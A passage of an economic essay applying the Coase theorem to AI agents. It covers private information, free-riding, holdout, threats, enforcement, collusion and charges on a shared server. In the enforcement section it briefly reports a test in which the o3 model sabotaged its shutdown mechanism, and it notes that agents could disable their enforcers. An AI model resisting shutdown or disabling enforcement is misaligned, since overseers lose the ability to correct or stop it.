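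The theorem applies only when the ranges of *v* and *c* overlap, so that neither party can be sure a deal is worth making. If every possible loss were above 0.6 and every possible cost below 0.5, both parties would accept a price of 0.55. The language models in Liang and Xu's experiment nearly always reached a deal, but they had this advantage, because every sale up to the level of demand was worth making.

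The theorem also requires that every value within the ranges is possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Every worthwhile trade then happens at a fixed price of 2.

### Why each side shades its claim

Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, explains the motive with an apple-grower who can pay a beekeeper to keep one more bee. If the grower offered exactly what the bee was worth to him, the beekeeper would accept whenever the deal was worthwhile, but the grower would gain nothing. The grower therefore offers less, sometimes less than the beekeeper's cost even though the bee is worth more to the grower than that cost.

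Letting both sides propose a price does not solve the problem. Suppose the victim names an offer and the polluter names a demand at the same time. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, the polluter stops and receives the average of the two. If the victim's loss is 0.9 and the polluter honestly demands its cost of stopping, an honest offer of 0.9 would bring the victim an average gain of about 0.20. An offer of 0.6 would bring it 0.27, because the victim would save more on the deals that still go through than it would lose from the deals that fail.

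The polluter has the same incentive to exaggerate. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite take from earlier work by Chatterjee and Samuelson, the victim offers ⅔*v* + 1/12 and the polluter demands ⅔*c* + 1/4. If *v* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, the victim offers 0.48 and the polluter demands 0.52, so they miss a joint gain of 0.2. They reach a deal only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. No voluntary, self-financing scheme can do better on average than this simple game.

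Private information also undermines the invariance claim. If the victim holds the right instead, the polluter has to buy permission to pollute, and in the same game it succeeds only if *c* exceeds *v* by at least 1/4. When the two numbers are within 1/4 of each other, which happens in 44% of cases, pollution occurs if the polluter started with the right but not if the victim did.

Laboratory subjects also bargain less successfully when they have less information. In Hoffman and Spitzer's test of the theorem, groups with one controller and known payoffs chose the efficient outcome in 89.5% of decisions. Deryugina and colleagues report that success rates were substantially lower with limited information and joint controllers. They also cite a review that found people were less willing to trade when one side knew more than the other.

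### Why faster agents have the same motive

Exchanging offers faster would not help AI agents get around the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which already assumes that messages are free and instant. Its proof uses the revelation principle to cover every possible bargaining procedure. For any procedure in which each party follows its best strategy, a program could collect each party's report of how much the deal is worth to it, compute how that party would have bargained, and produce the same result. A party that could gain by lying to the program could also have gained by bargaining differently, so its original strategy would not have been its best. Every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which both parties report honestly, and none of those equivalents is efficient, voluntary and self-financing at once.

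Two agents who miss a worthwhile deal can try again a millisecond later, but an agent that expects a second chance loses less by opening with an aggressive demand, so it has more reason to make one. Speed reduces the losses from delay, which matters if the alternative is weeks of human haggling, but it doesn't give agents an incentive to be honest about what a deal is worth to them.

### Whether agents could prove their valuations

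A software agent might be able to prove how much a deal is worth to it, which people rarely can. It could let the other side, or a trusted program, inspect the instructions that specify this value.

If both agents could prove their true numbers, private information would no longer be an obstacle. Neither would need to be forced to disclose, at least if the two would split any known gain evenly. A victim with a loss of 0.5 would want to prove it, because the polluter might otherwise suspect a larger loss and demand more. Only victims with the largest losses would prefer to stay silent, so the polluter could infer a large loss from silence.

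An agent can prove only what its instructions contain. A principal that loses 0.9 can instruct its agent never to pay more than 0.68. The agent can then truthfully prove its limit, but the principal now understates the loss in the agent's place. To prevent this, the proof has to rest on evidence that the principal does not control, such as a server's own log of delayed jobs. A polluter's cost of stopping is probably harder to document, because it depends on what the polluter would have earned by carrying on.

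If only one side proves its private information, the outcome can be efficient, but the other side takes nearly all the gain. Suppose the victim proves that its loss is 0.9 and the polluter then names a price for stopping. The polluter will ask for just under 0.9 whenever stopping costs it less than that. Every worthwhile deal goes through, but the victim gains almost nothing, so it would not supply the proof without a guaranteed share.

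### What the other escape routes cost

An outsider can subsidize the deal so that neither side gains by lying. Suppose that whenever the reported *v* exceeds the reported *c*, the victim pays *c* and the polluter receives *v*. Neither can then improve its own price by misreporting. But if *v* is 0.9 and *c* is 0.3, the outsider has to add 0.6, which is the whole gain from the deal. The subsidy averages 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no efficient voluntary scheme can work with a smaller average subsidy. The subsidy would also attract fraud, since two agents with the same owner could invent a harm, report a *v* of 1 and a *c* of 0, and collect a payment of 1.

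A government can instead make participation compulsory. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, argued that private information leaves a role for policy of this kind. As Maskin describes it, Farrell's proposal uses a scheme by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. Each party's payment reflects the average effect of its report on the other party, so each does best by reporting honestly, and the scheme needs no subsidy. However, some parties end up worse off than with no deal. In the example here, if the two sides share the expected gain evenly, any victim with a loss below about 0.41 would expect to lose by taking part, as would any polluter with a cost above about 0.59.

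The parties could also commit to a bargain before they know their numbers. Each would then gain 1/12 on average, so both would sign willingly. Developers could build such a commitment into agents before deployment, when nobody knows which agent will harm which. Something would still have to hold an agent to the bargain after it learned that it would lose from it.

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that both parties care only about their average monetary payoff. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough or if payments sufficiently change how much they value the object. This complicates the Coase theorem, because such wealth effects can also make the outcome depend on who held the right. The result offers little help to an agent trained to maximise its expected reward, which is indifferent to risk.

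Adding traders can help too. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many studies showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. No single trader can then affect the price much, so a trader who shades a bid or asking price mostly loses deals. Maskin concludes that one beekeeper and one apple-grower have trouble reaching a deal because each has bargaining power, and that they would have the same trouble trading an ordinary good.

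He illustrates this with many beekeepers and an equal number of growers. Each beekeeper's cost of keeping another bee is between 1 and 3, and only she knows it. If beekeepers can direct their bees to the growers who pay, a price of about 1.54 balances supply and demand. About 27% of the beekeepers keep an extra bee, and the result is almost efficient.

Agents can free-ride on a bargain when those that don't pay can't be excluded from its benefits. A server can sell faster service to the agents that pay for it. But if a group of agents pays a heavy user to send less traffic, every agent on the server benefits, including those that paid nothing.

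### Free-riding on other agents' deals

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, argue that earlier treatments of the theorem overlooked the decision to take part. In their model, each party first decides independently whether to join the negotiation, and those who join then bargain efficiently among themselves.

Suppose ten agents share a server with a heavy user. Each would gain 1 if the heavy user stopped, and it would stop if paid 5.5. The joint surplus from the deal is 4.5. The agents that join split the cost equally, so at least six must join for the deal to be worth making. An agent that stays out gets the benefit free if the deal goes ahead.

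An agent therefore gains by joining only if exactly five of the other nine join. If six or more do, the deal would have gone ahead anyway and joining just adds a cost. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent joins with the same probability, at which it is indifferent between joining and staying out. If P(*k*) is the chance that exactly *k* of the other nine join, this requires

P(5) × (1 − 5.5/6) = Σₖ P(*k*) × 5.5/(*k* + 1), for *k* from 6 to 9

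The left side is the expected gain from being the sixth member, and the right side is the expected cost of joining a deal that did not need another member. In the solution, each agent joins with probability about 0.131. On average only 1.3 agents join, and the deal succeeds with probability 0.00065, or about once in 1,500 tries. The expected joint surplus is 0.003.

There are better equilibria, in which exactly six agents join. Each of the six gains 1/12 and would lose it by leaving, because the deal would collapse. The four outsiders gain 1 each. This outcome is efficient, but every agent would rather be one of the four, and a joining cost of more than 1/12 would keep the six away. Dixit and Olson likewise found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and they found that even very small transaction costs could destroy the efficient equilibrium.

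Refunding the cost of joining is not an easy fix. *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) points out that the parties would first have to negotiate the refund, and that this negotiation has its own costs.

AI agents could plausibly bring the cost of joining well below 1/12, and they could draw lots to decide which six should pay. The six chosen would each have a reason to comply. But an agent could escape the draw by claiming that the heavy user did not bother it, so drawing lots works best where the other agents can check such claims. A standing club of agents that bargains for its members would also have to settle who must belong.

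Separate deals sometimes avoid the problem. Deryugina and colleagues argue that one polluter can bargain efficiently with each of many victims in turn if harms and clean-up costs rise in proportion to emissions, there are no fixed costs and the polluter has no market power over the victims. This also seems to require that the polluter can reduce the harm to one victim at a time. None of the ten agents on the server would pay 5.5 alone for a benefit of 1, even if costs were proportional.

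The ability to exclude non-payers does not always solve the problem either. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) studied goods that a group can deny to outsiders, and found cases in which the only equilibrium is inefficient because some agents do better by negotiating for access later. Suppose a data cache costs 5 to build and is worth 4 to each of two agents. If they build it together and split the gain, each gets 1.5. If one waits until the other has built it, the cost is already spent, and an even split of the 4 that access is worth gives the latecomer 2. A later paper by Paltseva and Ellingsen, *Confining the Coase Theorem*, found that two players who can contract freely about their behaviour still reach efficient outcomes in its model. But with voluntary participation and more than two players, bargaining can be inefficient in every equilibrium it considers.

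Dixit and Olson propose a form of coercion as the remedy, and Maskin's version is fairly mild. When the beekeepers cannot control where their bees go, the efficient contract pays 1.5 for each extra bee, and about a quarter of the beekeepers accept. Three-quarters of the growers, drawn at random, pay 0.5 each. The government then charges 0.5 to any grower who has not signed. Growers now do better by signing, because a signer has only a three-in-four chance of paying and the number of bees is the same either way.

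The government does not need to know what pollination is worth, because it copies the fee from the contract. But by Maskin's figures, the 37.5% of growers who value pollination least would pay more on average than the extra bees are worth to them. He also assumes the group will choose the contract with the largest joint surplus, and concedes that this assumption is harder to defend when there are many parties.

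### Holdout

Another remedy for free-riding is a contract that takes effect only if all ten agents sign. Each then pays 0.55 and gains 0.45, and nobody can benefit without paying. But if one agent refuses, the other nine could gain about 0.39 each by writing a new contract without it, so they would be tempted to do so. Software might help by binding them in advance not to write one.

Requiring every signature also gives every agent a veto. The last agent to sign could insist on paying nothing and demand up to 3.5 from the others, which is all they stand to gain. This holdout problem also affects anyone who needs permission from many owners, such as a railway company buying land along a route or an AI agent combining data from many sources.

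Suppose a project is worth 12 and needs ten permissions, each of which costs its owner 1 to give. The joint surplus is 2. An owner that expects the other nine to accept 1 each can ask for as much as 3. But if all ten ask for just 1.25, the total is 12.5 and the project fails.

Private information makes this worse, even if no owner tries to exploit its veto. If the buyer offers each owner a price that 90% of owners would accept, ten owners will all accept about 35% of the time. With a hundred owners, the chance is about 0.003%.

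A buyer can weaken each veto by finding substitutes, for example by designing the project so that any ten of fifteen data sources will do. Otherwise an authority can allow compulsory purchase, but it must then set the compensation without knowing what the permissions are worth to their owners, so it may force through a project whose gains are smaller than the owners' losses.

Holdout doesn't always prevent a deal. In 2002, American Electric Power bought all 90 houses in Cheshire, Ohio, after residents raised health concerns about ash from its power plant and their lawyers threatened to sue. It paid well above market value. Deryugina and colleagues note that the company solved the coordination problem by dealing with everyone itself, although its power as the only buyer may have made the outcome inefficient.

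Evidence from oil fields suggests that bargaining can break down even in fairly small groups. Companies that drill into the same reservoir take oil from one another, so all of them can gain by agreeing on how to exploit it. In a study by Gary Libecap and Steven Wiggins, groups of four or five companies could negotiate an agreement. Groups of 10 to 12 could agree only to ask the state to intervene, and larger groups could not agree on anything. A follow-up study found that unequal information also hampered these contracts. Software could handle the paperwork for a much larger group of AI agents, but the agents would still have reasons to free-ride or hold out.

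### Three firms with no stable deal

Bargaining can also fail among as few as three parties, even when they all know everyone's profits and all take part. In 1981 the economists Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen published an example in which smoke from two factories, A and B, harms a laundry, C. The factories have the right to pollute. Profits are in thousands of dollars.

| Agreement | Profit of the firms that agree | Profit of the firm left out | Total |
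|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3 + 8 + 24 = 35 |
| A and B | 15 | C: 24 | 39 |
| A and C | 31 | B: 8 | 39 |
| B and C | 36 | A: 3 | 39 |
| All three (A and B close) | 40 | – | 40 |

The efficient outcome is for C to pay both factories to close. To keep any pair from leaving that deal, A and B must together receive at least 15, A and C at least 31, and B and C at least 36. Adding these requirements counts each firm twice, so the three firms need at least (15 + 31 + 36)/2 = 41, but they have only 40. In game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving, and here it is empty.

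For example, suppose A gets 4.75, B gets 9.75 and C gets 25.5. B and C get 35.25 between them, so they can do better by leaving and sharing 36. A falls back to 3 and can then tempt one of them away with a better offer. Aivazian and Callen expected the firms to go on making and breaking agreements forever. Vind (1992), in *The Empty Core or the Empty Theorem*, quotes their conclusion that an empty core makes the theorem impossible to prove.

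Stability also depends on who holds the entitlement. If C had the right to clean air, it could close both factories and earn 40 without anyone's agreement. No group could do better, so the efficient outcome would be stable.

In *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, Coase accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion. He calculated that if the cycle never ended, with each new pair splitting its gain evenly and each agreement lasting equally long, profits would average about 4.33 for A, 9.33 for B and 25.33 for C. All three firms would do better under the original deal, and they could foresee this.

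Coase also objected that contracts which anyone may leave at will are peculiar. The firms could agree that A and B would each pay C 10 for every period in which they reopened, and that if C made a separate deal with A or B, it would pay the excluded firm 20. Any pair that left would gain at most 0.75 and lose 20. He ended by comparing detailed study of a world without transaction costs to divination from "the entrails of a goose".

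The penalties keep the deal stable once the firms have signed it, but the firms must first agree on a division, and under any division some pair could do better on its own. Binding contracts can resolve this too. If B and C first bind themselves to act as one party, that party can bargain with A over the last 1 of profit. The firms would race to form the first pair, because the firm left out would have much less to bargain with. All this requires contracts that an agent cannot leave, since without them faster agents would only make and break agreements more quickly.

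Zhao (2006) proposes a different fix based on moving the firms' resources to their best uses. In this example, each firm could put half its capacity into each of its two possible pairs. The total would be 41, exactly enough for stability. But this assumes that half-sized operations earn half as much, which may not be true of a laundry next to two smoky factories.

Side payments can make an agreement stable. *Stability in Combinatorial Markets with Side Payments* (Grosz and Vanoli, 2026) studies markets in which agents trade bundles of goods, and identifies cases that have a stable outcome only if some of the agents can pay one another outside the market. But even with a single seller, computing the most valuable set of trades is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case quickly. Earlier work cited in the paper found that when traders also have limited budgets, computing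 the best stable outcome belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder still. Many practical cases may be much easier, but even agents that communicate instantly could need a long time to work out which deal to make.

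## Initial rights, threats and enforcement

Who held the right to the air determined whether the two factories and the laundry could reach a stable deal. For much of what AI agents do, nobody has decided who holds such rights. Few laws specify how many restaurant tables an assistant may reserve and then cancel, or how much one agent may slow another's jobs on a shared server.

Where the law doesn't assign the right, the software does so by default. A holds the right if the server answers every request, and B holds it if the server admits A only with B's permission. In the server example, each agent is better off by 11 when it holds the right, which is more than the largest possible joint surplus of 5, yet the engineer who chooses between these designs may see the choice as only a technical setting.

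A right worth that much gives A and B a reason to fight over it. If each spends 3 on lawyers, lobbying or extra capacity to win it, they lose more than the best bargain can bring them. Medema classes such efforts as rent seeking, spending resources to capture a gain instead of creating one, and notes that this defeats the efficiency claim. But Medema also cites a 2001 paper by the economist Patrick Schmitz showing that parties with private information may reach an efficient deal even when nobody has assigned the right.

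### What people ask and what they would pay

Even with a clear right and free bargaining, the outcome can depend on who starts with the right. Suppose B's principal lets it spend at most 1 on the problem. If A holds the right, B cannot afford the 2 that A needs to cut back, so A sends 3 units. If B holds the right, A buys permission for 2 units as before. B's loss here is financial, so B could borrow the money and repay it from the 5 that the deal saves. A household that loses sleep saves no money from a quieter night, so it may be unable to repay a loan.

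Owning a thing can also change its value to someone who has enough money to buy it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs that cost $6 in shops to half a class of 44 students and let them trade with the other half. If owning a mug did not affect its value, about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In four rounds, the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, and the median buyer would pay between $2.25 and $2.75.

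The same students had just traded tokens that the experimenters redeemed for cash. Those markets produced 12, 11 and 10 trades, compared with a predicted 11, so confusion about the rules or the effort of trading cannot explain the shortfall in mug sales. Kahneman and colleagues attributed it to the endowment effect, the extra value people place on a thing once they own it.

A later experiment added a group of "choosers", who could take home either a mug or a sum of money. Sellers faced the same choice, except that they already had the mug. The median seller valued it at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. Differences in wealth cannot explain this, and most of the gap between sellers and buyers seems to come from reluctance to give up the mug rather than reluctance to spend money.

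Kahneman and colleagues also let 35 pairs of students bargain without a time limit. When one student in each pair held a ticket worth $3 to its owner and $5 to the partner, 29 pairs traded. When one student instead owned a chocolate bar, 7 pairs traded, although random allocation implied about 17.5 worthwhile trades.

Suppose a household values quiet as the students valued the mugs, and making noise is worth $5 to its neighbour. If the household has the right to quiet, it demands $7.12 to allow the noise, so the neighbour stays silent. If the neighbour has the right to make noise, the household offers only $2.87 and the noise continues. The invariance claim fails because the outcome depends on who holds the right. It is also unclear which outcome has the larger joint surplus, because the household's loss from noise is $7.12 if measured by what it would accept and $2.87 if measured by what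 it would pay.

Scholars dispute how far this effect extends beyond the laboratory. *Against Endowment Theory*, a law review article, argues that the effect disappears when researchers change their procedures to exclude other explanations. Kahneman and colleagues themselves expected no effect for goods that people hold only to resell.

### Which price an agent should use

An agent that bargains for a principal has to choose between the two prices. Studies of human intermediaries offer some guidance. Arlen, Spitzer and Talley (2002), in *Endowment Effects Within Corporate Agency Relationships*, found no significant endowment effect among people acting as a firm's agents, who may have thought mainly about what an entitlement would sell for. Arlen and Tontrup (2015), in *Does the Endowment Effect Justify Legal Intervention?*, found that most people traded once they shared the decision with an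 agent or other voters. Some chose such arrangements to overcome their own reluctance to trade.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked small open models for buying and selling prices of the same objects. The models' selling prices were lower than their buying prices, the reverse of the human pattern. Tak and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may push them towards "fair" prices. An agent with this pattern could sell its principal's right for less than it would then pay to get it back.

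*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested models as bidders in an auction where bidding one's true value is always a best strategy. The models bid too low by 2.67 on average, and by 3.40 when the instructions described payment as a deduction from an initial endowment, a change in wording that altered the price but not the payoffs.

Models also put very different prices on a user's discomfort. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), several models accepted between €1 and €5 on the user's behalf for a painful stimulus at half the tolerance threshold. GPT-4o's minimum was almost €150, and Mixtral rejected every sum. These models are now old, but the spread is a good reason for an agent to get the price from its principal.

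An agent should probably reproduce the gap between selling and buying prices for things its principal uses and would miss. If a household would want $7.12 to give up its quiet, an agent that sells it for $3 has served the household badly. A quota of server requests is more like the tokens, and an agent would miss good deals by demanding extra for it just because its principal already had it. The other side cannot easily check which kind of thing is for sale, so an agent can falsely claim attachment to justify a high price.

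### Threatening a fourth unit

An entitlement can cover actions that its holder would never take for their own sake. Suppose A can send a fourth unit of requests, which clogs its own connection, lowers its gain from 12 to 11 and raises B's loss from 10 to 18. Sending 2 units is still efficient. If A may send as much as it likes and the agents split the gain from agreement equally, the result depends on what A threatens to do without a deal.

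| A's threat | A's payoff with no deal | B's payoff with no deal | B pays A | A ends with | B ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send 3 units | 12 | −10 | 3.5 | 13.5 | −8.5 |
| Send 4 units | 11 | −18 | 7 | 17 | −12 |

If A and B split the gains from a deal equally, A ends up with (5 + *a* + *b*)/2, where *a* is A's payoff without a deal and *b* is B's loss without one. A therefore benefits from any threat that would hurt B more than it would hurt A. The fourth unit lowers *a* by 1 and raises *b* by 8, so A earns an extra (8 − 1)/2 = 3.5 from a harm it does not want to cause.

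Economists saw this problem early. In 1964 Stanislaw Wellisz joked that Coase's analysis "opens up magnificent business prospects" for anyone who can annoy others enough, and Jerome Rothenberg later predicted a profitable industry selling protection from harm. Where polluters must compensate their victims, people can also threaten to move in next to the smoke unless the polluter pays them to stay away.

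Defenders of the theorem replied that extortion only moves money from B to A. If B pays, A never sends the fourth unit and the joint surplus is still 5. That is correct as long as nobody spends anything on making or resisting threats, but A might rent extra capacity to make its threat look serious, and B might pay for defences. Coase had excluded spending "solely to establish a claim" in a footnote to his 1959 article, but he did not repeat the exclusion in 1960, and Medema calls the omission a mystery.

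Harold Demsetz also argued that competition between extortionists would drive their price to zero. This seems doubtful for an open server, because sellers compete when a customer needs only one of them, but B gains little by paying off one agent if the next can still flood the server. *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’ the Coase theorem, the extortion problem* (2014), Medema's history of the dispute, found that each economist's conclusion about the theorem depended on the assumptions in their model.

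### When B should believe the threat

If the agents meet only once and B knows A's payoffs, B can ignore the threat. Once B has refused, A gets 12 from sending 3 units and 11 from sending 4, so it will send 3. The threat becomes credible if A expects to meet more victims. Carrying it out lowers A's payoff by 1, which A recovers if its reputation persuades even one later victim to pay the extra 3.5.

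A's principal could also build the threat into the agent. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that a principal can often get a better deal by sending a negotiator who is less eager to agree. A developer may be able to choose an agent's goals quite freely, whereas a person has limited control over what a human negotiator wants. If A's principal adds a reward of 2 for sending the fourth unit after a refusal, the agent values that action at 13, more than the 12 it gets from sending 3. B should then believe the threat, provided it can verify how the principal has set up the agent.

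B's principal can respond with an agent that never pays more than 3.5. If A's agent insists on 7, they make no deal, A sends 4 units and the joint surplus is −7. Hadfield and Koh warn of such a race to the bottom, in which each principal makes its agent tougher until the agents lose the gains they were supposed to divide.

B has some protection if it can leave. If it can move its jobs to another server for 9, neither 3 nor 4 units can cost it more than that, and the fourth unit adds nothing to A's bargaining power. Limiting A's entitlement to 3 units would also remove the threat, and A could still do everything it wants to do for its own sake. But whoever sets the limit must know how many units A wants for its own sake, and A has a reason to overstate that number.

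Courts face a similar difficulty with human threats. Ginsburg and Shechtman, in *Blackmail*, point out that a key employee may lawfully threaten to resign unless the employer raises his pay, even when the employer is especially vulnerable. They add that legal writers have struggled to distinguish such bargains from blackmail. Asking whether the threatener would take the action anyway works on the server, where the table gives A's gains, but it is much less useful when only A knows them.

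### Copies that multiply claims

Paying an agent to hold back also makes it profitable to own more such agents. In 1966 the economists David Bramhall and Edwin Mills made this objection about polluters. Charges lower polluters' profits and drive some out of business, while payments for restraint raise profits and attract new polluters. Long-run pollution would then depend on who initially held the right, contrary to the invariance claim.

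Starting another copy of an agent may cost far less than starting another factory. Suppose a copy costs 0.5 to run and B pays each newcomer 2 to stay off the server. The copies' owner makes 1.5 on each one and has no reason to stop at one. B will eventually leave or refuse to pay.

*The World(s) in the Model(s)* (Medema 2014) describes two replies to the original objection. Guido Calabresi, who had raised it, later decided that the parties could bargain over entry too. This reply is hard to apply to copies, because B would have to pay every agent that anyone might create to hold back. Warren Nutter argued that legal rules would affect only how much each plot of land earned its owner, not how owners used the land. Nobody can copy land the way they can copy an agent, so his argument fits agents better if the right belongs to something scarce, such as a server, which has a fixed capacity at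 any given time.

A quota for each agent therefore creates an incentive to copy agents, but a share of the server's capacity does not. A quota for each principal also works, as long as one principal cannot pose as many. Computer scientists call the use of many false identities to gain influence a Sybil attack, and preventing it requires some check on which principal each agent acts for.

### Holding an agent to a deal

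Suppose B pays A 3.5 in advance to send only 2 units. A can keep the money and gain another 2 by sending 3 units anyway. A human who broke the agreement this way might lose property or reputation. An agent usually owns nothing that a court could seize, and its principal can delete it and start another under a new name. Even an agent that keeps its name may behave differently after its developer updates the underlying model.

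Tomašev and colleagues describe a bargain that depends on a lasting identity. In their lodging example, one of the two assistants can give way in return for payment in a currency for agents, then later spend the money on a request that matters more to its user. The trade is useful only if the assistant's account still exists and other agents honour the currency. They also propose verifiable credentials, digital statements that others can check, as part of the infrastructure for trust. A credential could link an agent to its principal, so that a court could make the principal pay for a breach.

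Escrow requires less trust in either side. A third party holds B's payment and releases it only if the server's log shows that A kept to 2 units. A gets 13.5 if it complies and 12 if it uses a third unit and the log records the breach, so it complies if the log records every breach. If the log misses some breaches, A weighs its gain of 2 from cheating against the chance of losing the money in escrow. A payment of 3.5 is enough to deter cheating only if the log records at least 57% of breaches. If it records 20%, A must have at least 10 at risk, so it would have to deposit 6.5 of its own money. An agent cannot recover a forfeited deposit by returning under another name, but an agent without money cannot make a deposit.

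Software can release the payment automatically, as it did for the coded contracts in CT-Bench. This works for terms a program can check, such as the number of requests, but less well for a promise to keep data confidential, because a breach may leave no trace in any log the program can read. The log must also be outside either agent's control, since B would profit from a false record of a breach.

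Agents that can read each other's code may sometimes need no third party to enforce cooperation. Hadfield and Koh discuss Moshe Tennenholtz's idea of a program equilibrium, in which each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program that can inspect the other's. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets −1 in the version of the game used earlier. A player that submits a different program triggers defection and gets −2 at best, so neither has a reason to change. But each player must be sure that the program it reads is the one that will run. Reading a language model's code would also reveal much less, because nobody can reliably predict from its billions of numerical parameters how it will act.

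### Deals with whoever controls enforcement

All these methods rely on an enforcer that the parties cannot overrule. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), the economist Daron Acemoglu considered bargains in which one party holds political power. If the Coase theorem applied to politics, rulers and citizens would always agree on efficient policies and compensate whoever lost from them. Acemoglu argued that they often cannot, because no outside authority can hold the state to its promises.

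Suppose a ruler takes 4 a year from an economy that produces 10. A reform would raise production to 20 but would also let the citizens remove the ruler. They could promise the ruler 7 a year in return for the reform, and both sides would gain. But after the reform the citizens would control the courts and the army, and nobody could make them pay. A ruler who foresees this blocks the reform. The ruler could instead promise to stay in power and take only 7, but the citizens could not stop the ruler from taking more once they had invested.

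*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test of this argument in which participants reached better joint outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if doing so meant handing political power to the other side.

A company that runs a server, its payment system and its escrow account has power similar to a ruler's over the agents that use them. It could sell B permanent priority, then sell the same priority to A a month later. Courts and competitors can normally restrain such a company, so the comparison is close only where neither can. An agent that could disable its own enforcer would also be in the ruler's position. Hadfield and Koh cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down.

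### Costs that fall on people outside the bargain

A bargain can satisfy every condition discussed so far and still produce no overall gain. Suppose A can send its third unit to a public library's server instead of the one it shares with B. A keeps its full gain of 12 and B's loss falls from 10 to 5, so their joint surplus is 7, more than the 5 they could reach by cutting back. B would pay A to do this. But if the library loses 5 from the extra traffic, the total for all three is 2, the same as before A and B bargained.

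The economist Holcombe argues that people who can bargain easily with one another shape public policy, while those with high transaction costs are left out. AI agents could widen that divide if they lower transaction costs only for their users.

Collusion between sellers, as with the German petrol stations, is the standard case. Suppose two pricing agents sell a product that costs $2 to supply, and ten buyers value it at $10, $9, $8 and so on down to $1. Competition pushes the price down to about $2. If the agents agree on $6, five buyers still purchase it.

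| Price | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| $6 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The buyers lose 26 and the sellers gain 20, for a net loss of 6. Easier bargaining and better enforcement would help the sellers keep to the deal.

If bargaining cost nothing, the buyers could pay the sellers between 20 and 26 to go back to $2. Stigler concluded in 1972 that in a world without transaction costs, "Monopolies would be compensated to act like competitors." But each buyer would prefer to let the others pay, as each of the ten agents on the server did.

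Pricing agents can also collude without making a deal. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent agents that set prices repeatedly ended up charging more than the competitive price. One explanation is that learning agents explore too little. An agent that rarely tries lower prices may never discover that undercutting its rival is profitable, and forcing it to explore more brings prices down. Simulated traders have reached a similar result even though they could only infer one another's trades from price movements. A ban on contracts between sellers' agents would not prevent this, because the agents never make one.

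## Taxes and charges set by a planner

When agents cannot make a deal, or make one that harms people outside it, an outside planner such as a government, a platform or the company that runs a server can charge for the harm. The agent causing the harm then does not have to negotiate with those it harms, or even know that they exist.

### The right charge on the server

Suppose the planner charges A 3 for each unit of requests.

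| Units A sends | A's gain | A pays | A keeps | B's loss | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 2 |

A keeps the most by sending 2 units, the efficient level. A then has 4, the planner has 6 and B has lost 5. The joint surplus in the last column includes what the planner collects, so the charge is only a transfer. It corrects A's behaviour but does not compensate B.

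The figure of 3 is the harm from the second unit. The third unit would do 5 of harm, but a charge of 5 on every unit would be too high because A would then stop at 1 unit. Any charge between 2 and 4 works, since the second unit is worth 4 to A and the third only 2. A charge below 2 moves money without changing what A does. Knowledge Problem's *Anatomy of Market Failure II*, an economist's blog post, makes the same point about subsidies with the example of a keen gardener whose flowers please the neighbours. If the gardener would plant no more flowers for an extra $20, paying the $20 adds nothing to the total.

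### When the parties can still bargain

The charge works in the table because A and B do not talk to each other. If they could talk, they would have a reason to cut the traffic further. Going from 2 units to 1 costs A 1 after the charge and saves B 3, so B can pay A anything between 1 and 3 to make the cut. Both are better off, but the planner loses 3 in revenue and the joint surplus falls from 5 to 4. They stop at 1 unit because cutting the last one would cost A 3 and save B only 2.

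In *Externality*, Buchanan and Stubblebine (1962) took up Coase's point that every externality has two parties, and argued that a planner that uses taxes at all should tax both. On the server, the planner could charge B a tax of 3 for each unit below 2 that B persuades A to give up. If B got A down to 1 unit, B would save 3 and pay 3 in tax, so it would have nothing left to offer A.

Giving the revenue to B would also prevent the over-correction, since A and B together would lose nothing to the planner and would bargain to 2 units as if there were no tax. But when bargaining is impossible, paying victims can remove their reason to limit the damage. Ruffin's *Externalities, Markets, and Government Policy* gives the example of a railway whose sparks burn a farmer's crops. The railway earns $100 from one train a day and $150 from two. The farmer earns $150 from one field and $160 from two, and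 each train destroys $60 of crops in each field. One train and one field give the largest total, $190. If the railway's tax goes to the farmer, the farmer is fully compensated for fires and plants the second field. Each train then costs the railway $120 in tax, which is more than it earns from the train.

The tax can also fail if the money goes to a third party. If the farmer has already planted two fields, a single train would owe $120 in tax, so the railway runs none and the total stays at $160. Neither side gains by changing its plan alone. If the two can bargain, they will still choose this outcome, because it gives them $160 between them, compared with $130 after tax at the efficient outcome.

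Ruffin adds that people will compete for the tax revenue and may waste all $60 of it on lobbying. That would reduce the total to $130. With no tax and no bargaining, the railway would run two trains, the farmer would plant one field, and the total would be $180. The tax in this example can raise the total by only $10, so lobbying over $60 of revenue could easily waste more than the tax gains.

### What the planner must know

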